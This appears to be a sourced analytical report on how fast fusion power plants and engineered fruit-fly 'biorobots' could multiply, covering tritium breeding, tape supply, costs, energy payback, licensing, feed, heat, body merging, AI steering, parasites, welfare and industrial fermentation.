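The tritium inventory is large because most of the fuel passes through the plasma without fusing. In the ARC-class plant modelled in *Tritium-Lean Fusion Power Plants with Asymmetric Deuterium-Tritium Transport and Pumping* (2024), only 2.6 per cent of the tritium burns on each pass. At that rate, a plant burning 61 kilograms a year would have to inject about 6.4 kilograms a day, then pump out nearly all of it, clean it and use it again. This loop would hold about 1 kilogram of tritium if each cycle took four hours, and about 5 kilograms if it took nineteen.

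Tritium also decays, with a half-life of 12.3 years. An inventory of 1 kilogram loses about 55 grams a year, and one of 5 kilograms loses about 280 grams, or 9 per cent of the plant's surplus. If S is the yearly surplus per plant, I the inventory and λ the decay rate of 0.056 a year, the fleet can grow at a rate of

r = S/I − λ

and it doubles in 0.69/r years. This assumes that all plants pool their surplus and that new ones are ready as soon as there is fuel for them.

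| Starting inventory | Ratio of 1.02 | Ratio of 1.05 | Ratio of 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 7 months | 2.8 months | 1.4 months |
| 5 kg | 3.7 years | 15 months | 7 months |
| 11 kg | 13 years | 3.1 years | 17 months |

Without tritium decay, the 15-month doubling time in the middle of the table would be just under 14 months. Decay slows growth most when the tritium surplus is small. At a breeding ratio of 1.02 and an inventory of 11 kilograms, it removes half the surplus, which makes the doubling time twice as long.

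Recent designs assume small tritium inventories. The ARC-class study used 0.40 kilograms for 481 megawatts of fusion power, which scales to about 0.9 kilograms for 1.1 gigawatts. The pilot plant described in *MANTA* (2024) needs 0.44 kilograms. With a predicted breeding ratio of 1.15, it would make enough tritium to start another plant like it every six months. *Yinsen* (2026), which describes a design for ships and remote sites, calculates a tritium doubling time of about 69 days. It also finds that the most effective way to shorten this time is to speed up the equipment that separates tritium from other forms of hydrogen.

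Older estimates were much less favourable. *Global supply of tritium for fusion R&D* (2018) reported inventories from less than 1 kilogram to almost 20 kilograms for a reactor of about 2 gigawatts. The top of that range is 11 kilograms at ARC's size, which is why the table includes that figure. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009), a sceptical review, cited calculations in which a doubling time of one year required a breeding ratio of about 1.5, or 2.6 if only 1 per cent of the fuel burned. Those calculations allowed for reserves of up to five days' fuel, which is 32 kilograms at 6.4 kilograms a day.

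The new estimates come from models of equipment that no one has run at full scale, so they could easily be too low. But a fleet that doubles every two and a half years needs a breeding ratio of only 1.03 if each plant requires an inventory of 5 kilograms, and 1.06 if each requires 11. Tritium would limit growth at that speed only if blankets bred barely more tritium than the plants burned, or if fuel processing took days. A shortage is a greater risk for the first few plants because they depend on the Canadian stock, which could start five plants at 5 kilograms each.

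### Superconducting tape

In September 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems ordered more than 10,000 kilometres of superconducting tape from the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura for ARC's magnets. The company called it the largest order of its kind, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). Deliveries could begin within one or two years, and Fujikura is expanding its factory to fill the order.

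SPARC contains about half as much tape as the new order. The company wouldn't disclose the price or how much tape each ARC will need. If one plant took 10,000 kilometres, which is only a guess, the 2,100 plants in the final year of the middle case would need 21 million kilometres. Tape makers would have to fill an order the size of the new one about every four hours. At that length, each extra $10 per metre would add $100 million to the cost of a plant.

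Manufacturing limits the supply of superconducting tape more than raw materials do. The superconductor is a film a few thousandths of a millimetre thick on a metal strip, and depositing it without flaws over long lengths of tape is slow. Doubling tape production thirteen times would be hard, but factories can add more copies of the same machine, which makes tape production easier to expand quickly than power station construction.

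The rest of the supply chain is still small. Fusion companies' spending on suppliers rose 25 per cent to $538 million in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion supply chain spend up, but challenges remain* (2026). At that pace, spending would double about every three years. The industry also reported that it still worries about special materials and fuel systems.

### What would the electricity cost?

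A fleet can keep doubling only if someone wants to buy the next plants. Building the plant accounts for most of the cost of fusion electricity. If investors need 8 per cent of their money back each year and a 400-megawatt plant runs 90 per cent of the time, each billion dollars of construction cost adds about $25 to the price of a megawatt-hour. If the plant runs only two thirds of the time, it adds about $34.

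*The Economics of Fusion Energy* (Killeen, 2026), a student project at Duke University, simulated the cost of fusion power 10,000 times for each stage of development. The median fell from $313 per megawatt-hour for a first plant to $45 for a mature one, which would be competitive with large solar and wind farms. By the same rule of thumb, a cost of $45 per megawatt-hour allows at most $1.8 billion for construction, or $4.50 per watt, with nothing left for staff or replacement parts.

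Whether fusion ever reaches that point depends on its learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls each time the total number of plants doubles. The table starts from Killeen's figure of $313.

| Learning rate | Cost after 7 doublings (128 plants) | Cost after 13 doublings (8,192 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $219 | $161 |
| 10 per cent | $150 | $80 |
| 20 per cent | $66 | $17 |

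Solar panels have had a learning rate of about 20 per cent for decades. Economists who doubt that fusion will be cheap expect a much lower rate, because fusion plants are large and complicated, and builders must adapt each one to its site. A fusion company may also wait years to see the result of a change, while a panel factory can test a change in its process within days. American fission reactors even became more expensive as companies built more of them. At a learning rate of 10 per cent, fusion would reach $80 per megawatt-hour, the price Commonwealth Fusion Systems uses to estimate the size of its market, only after supplying the whole world.

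The company replies that it will make its plants in factories, which fission companies seldom did. The finance professor Andrew Lo has a similar hope, according to MIT Sloan. He acknowledges the uncertainty about the first commercial reactors but thinks the industry might learn by doing, as others have. Smaller plants would help, because companies would have to build more of them to supply the same amount of power and so would get more practice. But neither side has any data on fusion, and the choice between 5 and 20 per cent changes the final cost almost tenfold.

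Killeen identifies data centres as the most promising customers for expensive early plants, and the costs of a data centre support this. A data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment, running on average at 71 per cent of its rated power, uses about 7.1 million megawatt-hours a year. Paying $313 for each megawatt-hour instead of $83 would add about $1.6 billion a year, or 19 per cent, to the data centre's total cost. An owner might accept that to avoid a year's delay. Gas turbines would usually be a cheaper way to avoid it, though, so fusion would need some technology companies to value clean power highly.

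### Energy payback

A fusion plant also needs time to generate as much energy as was used to build it. No fusion power plant exists yet, so we can only set rough limits on that time. If a 400-megawatt plant contained 50,000 tonnes of steel and 500,000 tonnes of concrete, making these materials would take about 1.75 petajoules. Doubling that to cover manufacturing and construction gives 3.5 petajoules. The plant would generate 12.6 petajoules of electricity a year, so it would produce as much energy as its construction used in a little over three months.

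An estimate based on the plant's cost gives a longer time. The world economy uses about 5.6 megajoules of energy per dollar of output. At that rate, a $4 billion plant would take 22 petajoules to build and would need 21 months to generate that much energy. This method includes the energy used by every supplier and service, but it assumes that building a fusion plant uses as much energy per dollar as the average economic activity.

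Construction time matters more than this uncertainty suggests, because builders spend the energy years before the plant returns any. If P is the payback time and B the construction time, with energy use spread evenly over construction, the shortest time in which the fleet could double on its own energy is

B × ln 2 / ln(1 + B/P)

If construction takes four years, the two estimates give doubling times of 1.0 and 2.4 years. A solar farm that repays its energy in one year and takes half a year to build could double in 10 months. Fusion plants may therefore multiply no faster than solar farms, even if they repay their energy faster than today's solar panels.

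### Licensing

American and British law treats fusion more lightly than fission. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion plants under its rules for radioactive materials, which also cover particle accelerators, rather than its rules for reactors. Britain's Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants from nuclear site licences. A fusion plant can't have a runaway chain reaction, but it holds tritium and some of its metal becomes radioactive, so it still needs approval.

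A two-year wait for a permit wouldn't by itself lengthen the fleet's doubling time, because companies could apply for many sites in advance. The number of applications is a larger difficulty, because regulators would have to approve more than 2,000 plants a year near the end of the middle case. They could do that only if they accepted a standard design and checked little more than the site.

Plants would also need inspections after they opened, because an operator could dissolve uranium in ARC's liquid blanket, where neutrons would turn some of it into material for nuclear weapons. A 2024 study of this risk found that fission would add heat equal to less than about 15 per cent of the fusion power, so the heat probably wouldn't stop the operator. If thousands of plants opened around the world, governments would want to check what was in their blankets, and some might refuse to export the plants.

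### Would fusion outgrow solar power?

Solar power is far ahead of fusion. The panels installed in 2024 will produce about as much power, averaged over day and night, as 200 ARC plants. In the fastest-feasible-growth example, the fusion industry would stop expanding once it was building 212 plants a year, only slightly more than that.

If solar factories never grew beyond their 2024 output and panels lasted 30 years, the world's solar supply would level off at an average of about 2.3 terawatts. A fusion fleet that started with one plant in 2035 and doubled every two and a half years would overtake solar around 2066. If fusion switched to linear growth at 212 plants a year, it would overtake solar around 2083. Both dates are optimistic for fusion, because solar factories are still expanding and 2035 is the early end of the range estimated for ARC. Each year of delay also gives solar panels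 and batteries more time to get cheaper.

Fusion has better prospects where solar power is weakest. Far from the equator, panels produce little in winter, when demand is often highest, and batteries that store energy for a few hours can't save summer power for winter. The MIT Climate Portal describes a model of Europe in which fusion grows with electricity demand from 2035 to 2050, then grows again until 2070 by replacing old wind farms as they are retired. After that it levels off, because its costs stop falling quickly.

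Saving land is a weaker argument for fusion over solar for now. The largest solar farm covers 312 square miles and peaks at 5 gigawatts. Commonwealth Fusion Systems says 13 of its ARC plants would match that peak on far less land. If the farm averages a quarter of its peak, three plants would match its yearly output. But even at that farm's unusually low output per square mile, panels generating all the electricity the world now uses would cover about 1.5 per cent of its land. If electricity use doubled three more times, they would cover 12 per cent, and crowded countries would run short of space much earlier.

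For fusion to grow faster than solar power while both are still expanding, companies would probably have to build each plant in about two years and cut costs by close to 20 per cent with each doubling. The fission industry has done neither consistently. Fusion could also overtake solar power more slowly, if energy use grew many times over and land or storage became the main expense. In that case, fusion's advantage would come after industry had already doubled several times using other energy sources.

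## Does the arithmetic of biological robots hold?

The multiplication behind the proposal is correct, and half a year's cereal harvest contains enough energy to breed the flies for ten billion biorobots. Breeding them in 100 days is much harder, because half of the growth would come in the last two days, when the flies would eat about as fast as all the plants on land grow. The weakest step is merging 100 million flies into one working body after the breeding, because no known animal does anything like it.

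### Fifty doublings

The proposer starts with 1,000 engineered flies of one milligram each, or one gram in total. Ten billion biorobots of 100 kilograms each would weigh a billion tonnes, about as much as all people and cattle. That is 10¹⁵ times the starting mass, which takes just under 50 doublings, or about 100 days if the flies double every two days. The proposer allows a few more days or weeks for metamorphosis.

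For most of that time the flies would need very little. They would weigh about 1,000 tonnes after 60 days and a million tonnes after 80, enough for ten million biorobots. The last doubling would add 500 million tonnes.

### How fast do fruit flies breed?

If each female leaves R daughters and a generation lasts T days, the population multiplies by R every T days, so it doubles every T × ln 2 / ln R days. Female fruit flies from an orchard in Washington state, kept in a laboratory at 25 °C, left about 79 daughters each, with a generation time of 16 days. That gives a doubling time of about two and a half days.

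*Comparative Developmental Times and Laboratory Life Tables* (Lin, Zhai and colleagues, 2014) reports slower growth at the same temperature. The flies fed on grapes, and about a quarter of the eggs died before the pupal stage.

| Flies | Growth rate per day | Doubling time | Time to grow 10¹⁵-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal | 0.35 | 2 days | 100 days |
| Laboratory food, 29 °C | 0.30 | 2.3 days | 115 days |
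| Laboratory food, 25 °C | 0.28 | 2.5 days | 123 days |
| Grapes, 25 °C | 0.17 | 4.1 days | 203 days |
| Laboratory food, 18 °C | 0.12 | 5.8 days | 288 days |

Two days is a little faster than any of these flies managed, but an engineered fly might reach it. The estimate of about one day in a footnote to Forethought's note assumes that every female lays 100 eggs a day from the day she becomes an adult. The Washington flies averaged about 18 eggs a day over nine days, and Lin and colleagues' flies took nearly three days to start laying.

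The fast rates also depend on warm, uncrowded conditions. The Washington larvae were raised at only 50 to 70 eggs per vial, and the adults were moved to a fresh vial every day. A day at 18 °C cut egg-laying by at least three quarters, although the females recovered as soon as they were warm again. Crowding slows development and produces smaller flies, according to the encyclopaedia article *Drosophila melanogaster*. It would be hard to avoid when raising a billion tonnes of flies.

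A fast-growing population also consists mostly of young animals. In a closely related fruit fly, eggs and larvae make up about three quarters of a steadily growing population, and adults only 8 per cent. On day 100, most of the proposer's flies would therefore still be eggs or larvae. Either the larvae would have to be able to merge, or the process would take about ten days longer.

### Energy and feed

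One commenter on the Forethought note explained that animals can multiply much faster than factories because they eat molecules that other organisms have already made, as if a lost civilisation had left machine parts lying everywhere. A factory has to smelt its materials from rock, which the commenter estimated takes about 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of machinery. The flies' speed therefore depends on a supply of plants that have already made these molecules, which is a slow process.

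The amount of feed depends first on how much energy a fly's body contains. Feedipedia's *Black soldier fly larvae (Hermetia illucens), dehydrated* gives 22.1 MJ per kilogram of dry matter for the larvae of a common farmed fly. If dry matter makes up 30 per cent of a living insect, that is about 6.6 MJ per kilogram of live weight. Measurements in *Nutrient Analysis of Less Common Invertebrate Prey Items* (May, Reppert and colleagues, 2023) imply similar figures for other insects, with 6.7 MJ per kilogram for live crickets and 5.4 for live termites.

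A billion tonnes of flies would therefore contain 6.6 exajoules (EJ; 1 EJ is 10¹⁸ joules). During the last doubling, the flies would store half of that in two days, at an average rate of 19 terawatts. Humanity uses energy from all sources at about the same rate.

The flies would have to eat much more energy than they store. If they turned 30 per cent of the energy in their feed into body mass, growing the whole billion tonnes would take 22 EJ of feed, including 11 EJ for the last doubling.

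An energy conversion rate of 30 per cent is slightly optimistic. *Feed Conversion, Survival and Development, and Composition of Four Insect Species* (Oonincx, van Broekhoven and colleagues, 2015) found that black soldier fly larvae raised on chicken feed or mixtures of food waste turned 17 to 24 per cent of their dry feed into dry body mass. The larvae hold more energy per kilogram than the feed, so they captured roughly 21 to 29 per cent of its energy. At 20 per cent, the flies would need 33 EJ.

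Heat lost in building tissue limits how far better design could raise the figure. *Growth in marine mammals* gives estimates, based on rats, pigs and cattle, that an animal uses 1.9 to 2.4 joules to store one joule of protein and 1.2 to 1.4 joules to store one joule of fat. Fruit flies are mostly protein. If they need the same amounts of energy, conversion could not exceed about 45 to 56 per cent, even if they digested everything and used no energy to stay alive. Fast growth also tends to come with high energy use for maintenance. *Metabolic Performance of Mealworms and Black Soldier Fly Larvae* (Nielsen, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) found that black soldier fly larvae grew faster than mealworms, but mealworms used less energy for maintenance.

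The table compares the 22 EJ with the yearly energy supply from three sources. It assumes yearly totals of 2.9 billion tonnes of cereals at 16 MJ per kilogram, 1 billion tonnes of rice straw at 15 MJ per kilogram, and 56 billion tonnes of carbon fixed by land plants at about 40 MJ per kilogram of carbon.

| Source | Yearly supply | Share the flies would need |
|---|---|---|
| All plant growth on land | 2,200 EJ | 1 per cent |
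| Cereal harvest | 46 EJ | 48 per cent |
| Rice straw | 15 EJ | 147 per cent |

The rice straw that the earlier objector wanted to buy would not be enough by itself. It is also mostly cellulose, lignin and silica, which fruit flies can't digest. A designer might give the flies gut microbes like those that help termites digest similar material, but termites grow slowly. Grain is much better feed, but taking half the world's harvest would starve people unless farmers had built up a reserve over many years.

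The rate at which the flies must eat is a bigger problem than the total amount of food. All the plants on land grow by about 12 EJ every two days, which is just enough for the last doubling if the flies ate every new leaf and root. To reach a billion tonnes on schedule, the flies would have to eat a stockpile. The last doubling would use about 700 million tonnes of grain, which is most of the grain now stored worldwide, and one more doubling would take twice as much.

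Feeding the finished biorobots would take even more food. At 100 watts each, ten billion of them would consume 32 EJ a year, equal to more than two thirds of the energy in the cereal harvest. Breeding ten million biorobots instead would need only 1.4 million tonnes of grain, about 0.05 per cent of the harvest, and their flies would be ready 20 days sooner.

### Nitrogen and minerals

Protein contains nitrogen, and animals can't take nitrogen from the air. May and colleagues measured 75 per cent protein in the dry matter of fruit flies, somewhat more than the 56 to 70 per cent in earlier studies. Laboratories calculate this kind of protein figure by multiplying the nitrogen content by 6.25, so the flies' dry matter was about 12 per cent nitrogen. A billion tonnes of live flies would contain about 36 million tonnes of nitrogen.

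In the experiments by Oonincx and colleagues, black soldier flies kept about half of the nitrogen in their feed. At that rate, the billion tonnes of flies would need feed containing about 72 million tonnes of nitrogen, roughly two thirds of the amount that farmers spread as manufactured fertiliser each year. The 1.4 billion tonnes of grain that would supply 22 EJ contain only about 23 million tonnes of nitrogen. Flies fed on grain would therefore run out of protein well before they ran out of energy.

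This shortage is easier to solve than a shortage of energy, because the flies excrete the nitrogen they don't keep, and microbes could turn it back into protein. Even with perfect recycling, the last doubling would add 18 million tonnes of nitrogen to the flies' bodies in two days, about 22 times what the world's ammonia factories make in that time.

Phosphorus is less of a problem. The measurements of May and colleagues imply that the flies would contain about four million tonnes, a fifth of the phosphorus in a year's phosphate fertiliser. Calcium could matter more if the biorobots had bones. A hundred kilograms of fruit flies contain about 75 grams of calcium, but a human body of that weight contains nearly 1.5 kilograms. The same weight of black soldier fly larvae would contain more than two kilograms, at the concentration Feedipedia gives. A biorobot could have a stiff outer shell like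 an insect's instead of bones, though a shell becomes very heavy on a large animal.

### Making feed from electricity

Fusion could free the biological route from its dependence on farmland. Electricity can split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Some soil bacteria get energy by combining the two, and use that energy to build their cells from carbon dioxide and ammonia. The dried bacteria make a flour that is about two-thirds protein.

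Growing a kilogram of dry bacteria takes about 0.44 kilograms of hydrogen. An electrolyser, which splits water, uses about 52 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of hydrogen, so making the hydrogen takes 23 kilowatt-hours, or 83 MJ. The bacteria contain about 22 MJ of chemical energy, which is 27 per cent of the electricity used. Capturing carbon dioxide, making ammonia, stirring the tanks and drying the product reduce the efficiency further, to perhaps 20 per cent.

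If electricity were converted to feed at a favourable 25 per cent efficiency, the 22 EJ of feed would take 88 EJ of electricity, or about four fifths of what the world now uses in a year. Generating that much in a year would take about 7,000 fusion plants of 400 megawatts each. Because the flies double every two days, making the feed for the last doubling as they ate it would take 255 terawatts, or about 640,000 plants, so fusion could supply the feed only if it were stockpiled in advance.

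Producing each watt of food this way takes four watts of electricity, so feeding the ten billion finished biorobots would take four terawatts, more than the world now generates. Each biorobot would in effect draw 400 watts day and night. A metal humanoid robot uses a similar amount while it works and almost none when switched off.

Replacing plants with electricity also removes most of the flies' energy advantage over machines, because that advantage comes from sunlight the plants have already captured. A kilogram of live fly takes 22 MJ of feed, compared with the commenter's 100 MJ for a kilogram of machinery. If the feed is made with electricity, a kilogram of fly takes 88 MJ.

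Bacterial flour would solve the shortage of protein, since a billion tonnes of it would contain about 110 million tonnes of nitrogen. But making it would require an ammonia industry not much smaller than today's, along with a great many tanks, electrolysers and power lines, which flies can't produce. Once the stockpile was gone, the biorobots' numbers could double only as fast as conventional industry could double the number of feed plants, which would take months or years. Solar panels could also power flour production, so this route doesn't depend on fusion.

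### Heat and housing

A fly population that doubled every two days would release a lot of heat. Each kilogram of flies would store about 26 watts in new tissue, which takes 88 watts of feed at 30 per cent conversion. If a third of the feed passed through undigested, the remaining 33 watts would be body heat, compared with about 1.4 watts per kilogram for a resting person. Without ventilation, a heap of these flies would warm by about one degree every two minutes. Fruit flies lay far fewer eggs above about 30 °C, so the heap would soon stop breeding.

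The breeder would therefore have to spread the flies out or cool them. At one kilogram per square metre, a billion tonnes would cover a million square kilometres, an area the size of Egypt. Keeping the flies in ventilated barns, with 100 tonnes in each, would require ten million barns, each able to remove more than three megawatts of heat. Builders would need to finish all the barns beforehand, although half would be in use only for the last two days.

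The proposer called the flies' inputs low-tech, which is true of the feed. But the buildings, fans and trucks that deliver the feed don't double every two days. Flies could live outdoors instead, but birds, spiders and cold nights would slow their population growth.

### Can 100 million flies become one body?

A 100-kilogram biorobot would take 100 million one-milligram flies, and Davidson had asked whether nature offers any example of such a merger.

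Cellular slime moulds are the nearest example. They live in soil as separate, single-celled amoebae. When food runs short, up to about 100,000 of them follow pulses of a chemical signal, crawl together and form a slug a few millimetres long. The slug moves towards light and then turns into a stalk with a ball of spores on top. About a fifth of the cells die to make the stalk.

Slime moulds are evidence for part of the proposal. They show that independent organisms can assemble, divide the work and even sacrifice themselves for a shared body, with hunger as a simple trigger. Hadshar and Davidson suggested that small self-copying machines might have instincts to stop multiplying under certain conditions and start building something else, which is roughly what slime moulds do.

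However, the slug has no bones, blood vessels or nerves, and its cells start out bare and in direct contact. Each fly has its own hard outer skin, gut and brain, and would have to break these down without killing the useful cells inside.

Size makes the coordination much harder. A small molecule takes about twenty minutes to diffuse one millimetre through tissue, but the time grows with the square of the distance, so diffusing one metre would take about forty years. Animals avoid this problem by laying out the body plan in a tiny embryo and then growing. A merged body would have to organise itself at full size. It would also need a working oxygen supply almost immediately, because active tissue dies if it is more than a fraction of a millimetre from a source of oxygen.

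Insect metamorphosis doesn't solve this, because the adult grows from a body plan that existed before the larva's body broke down. A fly maggot carries small clusters of cells that its embryo set aside, and each grows into a particular part of the adult, such as a wing, leg or eye. Much of the maggot's other tissue dissolves and feeds that growth. In a merged biorobot, 100 million animals would each have to supply the right part of a single body plan.

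The flies might walk to their places before dissolving, as army ants form bridges out of their own bodies. The proposer also expected people, ordinary robots or earlier biorobots to help. These helpers could put the flies into a mould with a ready-made skeleton and air tubes, though such parts would then have to come from a factory. Some faults would still appear only after a body had worked for weeks, so each round of testing would be slow unless designers could find the faults by simulation.

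Merging would probably not produce too much waste heat, although another participant worried that it would. A hundred kilograms of flies contain 660 MJ. If the body burned a third of that during a two-week metamorphosis, it would give off about 180 watts, roughly as much as two resting people. Heat is a much greater problem while the flies are breeding.

### Do large animals have to multiply slowly?

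Davidson's point that bigger organisms reproduce more slowly fits a rule of thumb that a population's minimum doubling time rises with the fourth root of body mass. A 100-kilogram animal weighs 10⁸ times as much as a fly, and the fourth root of 10⁸ is 100, so if the fly's doubling time is two and a half days, the larger animal's is about 250 days. For a 300-gram rat the rule gives 58 days, fairly close to the six weeks that Forethought cites.

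Individual species can multiply faster than the rule predicts. The pupa of the fall armyworm, a moth that attacks maize, weighs at least a hundred times as much as a fruit fly, so the rule predicts a doubling time of eight days or more. *Combining temperature-dependent life table data into Insect Life Cycle Model* measured 3.3 days at 28 °C. The moth population doubles this quickly because each female lays hundreds of eggs.

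The commenter who compared animals with factories argued instead that large animals multiply slowly mainly because they spend most of their energy maintaining themselves, so an animal designed for growth could multiply much faster. Another participant replied that a hummingbird uses energy about 100 times as fast per kilogram as an elephant, and the commenter agreed that the original argument had used a poor example.

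The need to shed heat explains at least part of the pattern. If a 100-kilogram animal grew as fast as the proposer's flies, it would have to lose more than three kilowatts of heat through about two square metres of skin. A racing cyclist gives off less than half of that and still overheats easily. The commenter suggested making large bodies flat, which would help them cool but be awkward for a worker that has to dig and carry.

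The proposer avoids this problem by keeping the flies small while they multiply, so the proposal depends entirely on merging them afterward. A less exotic design could avoid the problem without merging. A pig grows from a single cell to 100 kilograms in about nine months, including its time in the womb, and some fish lay millions of eggs. If a biorobot grew like a pig and laid 100,000 eggs that all survived, one mother would have ten billion grandchildren in 18 months.

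No animal combines the two abilities. Fish can lay so many eggs because each one is tiny, and almost all of the young die, whereas a piglet gets nearly four months of food and protection from its mother. Still, this design requires much less new biology than a merger of flies, and it would need about the same amount of feed, spread over a much longer period. Its 18 months is also short compared with the time needed to build an industry.

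### Who would steer the biorobots?

Davidson also asked how flies could adapt to the changing needs of an economy, as human workers do. He doubted that designers could put all the necessary behaviour into DNA, or that flies could learn to follow an AI's instructions. The proposer would control the finished bodies remotely, which removes the need for clever flies, but each body would still need nerves that turn radio signals into precise movements and send back what it sees and feels.

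Remote control also needs AI chips, which the biorobots are supposed to multiply. At Binder's central estimate of about a hundred workers per eight-chip server, ten billion biorobots would need 800 million chips. The industry made about ten million in 2025, enough to steer 125 million biorobots. The proposer acknowledged that a shortage of AIs might at some point hold back the biorobots until new chip plants and data centres were built.

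The estimate could be far too high. Animals walk and keep their balance largely through reflexes in the spinal cord, so an AI might only have to choose the task and correct mistakes. If steering took a hundredth of the computing, eight million chips would be enough for all ten billion robots. The estimate for brain-like computing is uncertain by much more than a factor of a hundred, so chips might limit the workforce severely or hardly at all.

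### Parasites and disease

One participant in the discussion warned that other organisms would try to eat and infest whatever the designers built. The proposer replied that cattle face the same threat and do well enough. But cattle have farmers, vaccines and genetic diversity. The flies would be nearly identical, so a germ that could kill one could probably kill them all.

Parasites can also breed as fast as their hosts. *Trichopria drosophilae* is a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of fruit flies, and its young eat them from the inside. *Evaluating the effects of short-term low temperature on the growth and development* gives its growth rate as 0.28 a day, the same as for the Washington flies at 25 °C. If a few wasps got in on the first day, flies that doubled every two days would outbreed them, and the number of wasps per fly would fall about 800-fold by day 100. If the flies bred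 as slowly as those on grapes, the number of wasps per fly could grow 60,000-fold in the same period, so the wasps would probably destroy the colony long before day 100.

Bacteria and viruses multiply much faster than wasps, and they already cause disease on insect farms. May and colleagues mention that their supplier switched to banded crickets because they resist a disease that affects the more common house cricket. A breeder could reduce the risk by keeping the flies in thousands of separate colonies and destroying any that fell ill. This would be practical for the first 60 days but difficult once the flies filled millions of barns.

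The flies' own evolution is a smaller danger. A mutant that lost the genes for merging might breed faster without them. If it grew 5 per cent faster, it would become about six times as common over 100 days, but would still be rare if it began as one fly in a billion. Mutants could become common if the breeder kept the same line going for years, so each new batch should start from fresh laboratory stock.

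### Welfare

One person in the thread asked whether assembling biorobots would raise major welfare concerns. It would, if the animals can suffer. A billion tonnes of one-milligram flies is 10¹⁸ individuals, about a tenth of a common estimate for all the insects alive today. Biologists disagree about whether insects feel pain, but flies avoid injury and can stay more sensitive after a wound heals. With this many flies, even a small chance that they suffer would matter, especially if crowding, overheating or disease killed many of them.

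The finished biorobots might be a more serious concern, since they would be as large as pigs and would need nervous systems able to control skilled movement. Designers could try to leave out the parts of the brain that produce suffering, but nobody knows exactly which parts those are. People born without the ability to feel pain often injure themselves badly because they don't notice burns or broken bones, so a biorobot without pain would need another way to detect damage. A remotely controlled body could send that information to the AI without feeling anything, if its designers knew how to build it that way.

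## What can engineered biology build today?

Engineered microbes already make drugs and food ingredients by the tonne, and small machines powered by living muscle can swim, walk or grip. But no engineered organism does heavy work, and nobody has designed a new animal. Biologists can synthesize as much DNA as a yeast cell contains, but they can't predict what body a new animal genome would produce. Even if they could, living tissue can't replace the steel, copper and silicon in a furnace, generator or chip, so biorobots would have to make and use equipment built from those materials, as people do.

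### Microbes in tanks

Industrial fermentation grows microbes in large tanks to make useful products. The largest tanks, in which yeast makes fuel alcohol without oxygen, reach 3,785 cubic metres, about one and a half Olympic swimming pools. Microbes that need oxygen grow in smaller tanks because larger ones take more power per litre to stir and aerate, according to *Using techno-economic modelling to determine the minimum cost possible*. *Real Case Study of 600 m3 Bubble Column Fermentations* describes engineered bacteria making an ingredient of the sweetener aspartame in a 600-cubic-metre tank.

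*Single Cell Protein Production From Ethanol* (Almeida Benalcázar, van Winden and colleagues, 2025) models a tank of the same size that grows edible microbes on alcohol and pure oxygen. It could produce up to 58,000 tonnes of microbes a year. At that rate, they would use 35 grams of oxygen an hour for each kilogram of liquid. Water in contact with air holds only about 7 milligrams per kilogram, less than a second's supply, so new oxygen has to dissolve as fast as the microbes use it. In the model, this is done by blowing so much gas through the tank that most of the oxygen escapes unused. Nobody has yet tested the tank at full size.

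Using oxygen that fast would release about 140 watts of heat per kilogram of liquid, roughly four times the estimate for a heap of fast-breeding flies. Without cooling, the tank would warm by two degrees a minute. Heat can be a problem even in small tanks. *Economical production of Pichia pastoris single cell protein from methanol* reports a pilot run in which researchers had to stop a 500-litre fermenter after 72 hours because the yeast gave off so much heat. They put the cost of the yeast at 29 yuan, or about $4, per dry kilogram. Soybean meal has a similar protein content and costs less than a tenth as much.

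The British company ICI faced the same competition while producing on a much larger scale. At Billingham, in north-east England, it grew bacteria in a single fermenter of 1,500 cubic metres and sold them as an animal feed called Pruteen. The bacteria ate methanol, an alcohol made from natural gas. In 1981 the plant was producing 4,000 tonnes a month, according to The Economist's *Protein made from bugs*, but gas prices were rising and ICI needed a more efficient process. Soya remained cheaper, and ICI stopped production later in the decade.

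ICI and the food company Rank Hovis McDougall planned to reuse the Pruteen pilot plant to scale up production of a fungus for people to eat, according to Chemistry World's *25 years ago in Chemistry in Britain*. The fungus became Quorn, which is still on sale, partly because people pay more for their own food than for animal feed. Drugs can sell for even more. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) describes a company that brews a starting material for an overdose treatment in 116,000-litre batches, each yielding one tonne, enough for about 100 million doses.

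Pruteen's scale remains unusual. Fish Farming Expert's *Gas-to-feed plant switched on in China* reported that a new plant in Chongqing would become the world's largest producer of microbial protein, at 20,000 tonnes a year. That is less than half of what ICI was making four decades earlier. The proposer's billion tonnes of flies would need 22 exajoules of feed. Supplying that would take about a billion tonnes of dried bacteria, which is what about 21,000 Pruteen plants would make in a year.

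### Animal cells in tanks

Makers of cultivated meat grow animal cells in similar tanks. Animal cells are fragile and divide about once a day, while many bacteria can divide every half hour. In principle, a single bacterium that got into the tank could have 280 trillion descendants in the time an animal cell takes to divide once. The tanks, pipes and air must therefore be sterile, which makes the plant expensive.

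Humbird (2021), in *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat*, estimated that a plant with 24 tanks of 20 cubic metres each would cost $328 million and make 6,800 tonnes of wet cells a year, at $37 per kilogram. Nutrients account for $22 of that and the plant itself for $12. A second method, which constantly replaces the liquid around the cells, would cost $51 per kilogram. Both figures are for a paste of cells and exclude the cost of turning it into food.

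Humbird also calculated how many cells a tank could hold. With an ordinary cell line, ammonia from the cells' own waste would stop growth at 7 grams of cells per litre. An improved line might reach 110 grams, but in tanks above 20 cubic metres carbon dioxide would build up first. Bubbling more gas through the liquid would remove it, but the bubbles can tear the cells apart. The cheapest tank size would be about 50 cubic metres, a thirtieth the size of ICI's fermenter.

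Feeding the cells on processed soya could cut the cost to about $22, although no one made a suitable soya feed at the time. Other forecasts vary widely. *Entomoculture* reviews several, including one that starts at $149 per kilogram and falls to $5.66 on optimistic assumptions.

In a newer model, from *Decoding cultured meat manufacturing* (Brenner, Lindermann and colleagues, 2026), a batch grows from a two-millilitre starter culture to a 20,000-litre tank and yields about two tonnes of cells after 30.7 days. The cells double nearly 26 times, once every 1.2 days on average, which is faster than the proposer's flies multiply. But the model assumes a cell density that industry has not yet achieved at this scale, and sterilising the liquid, cleaning the equipment and cooling the tanks all become bottlenecks.

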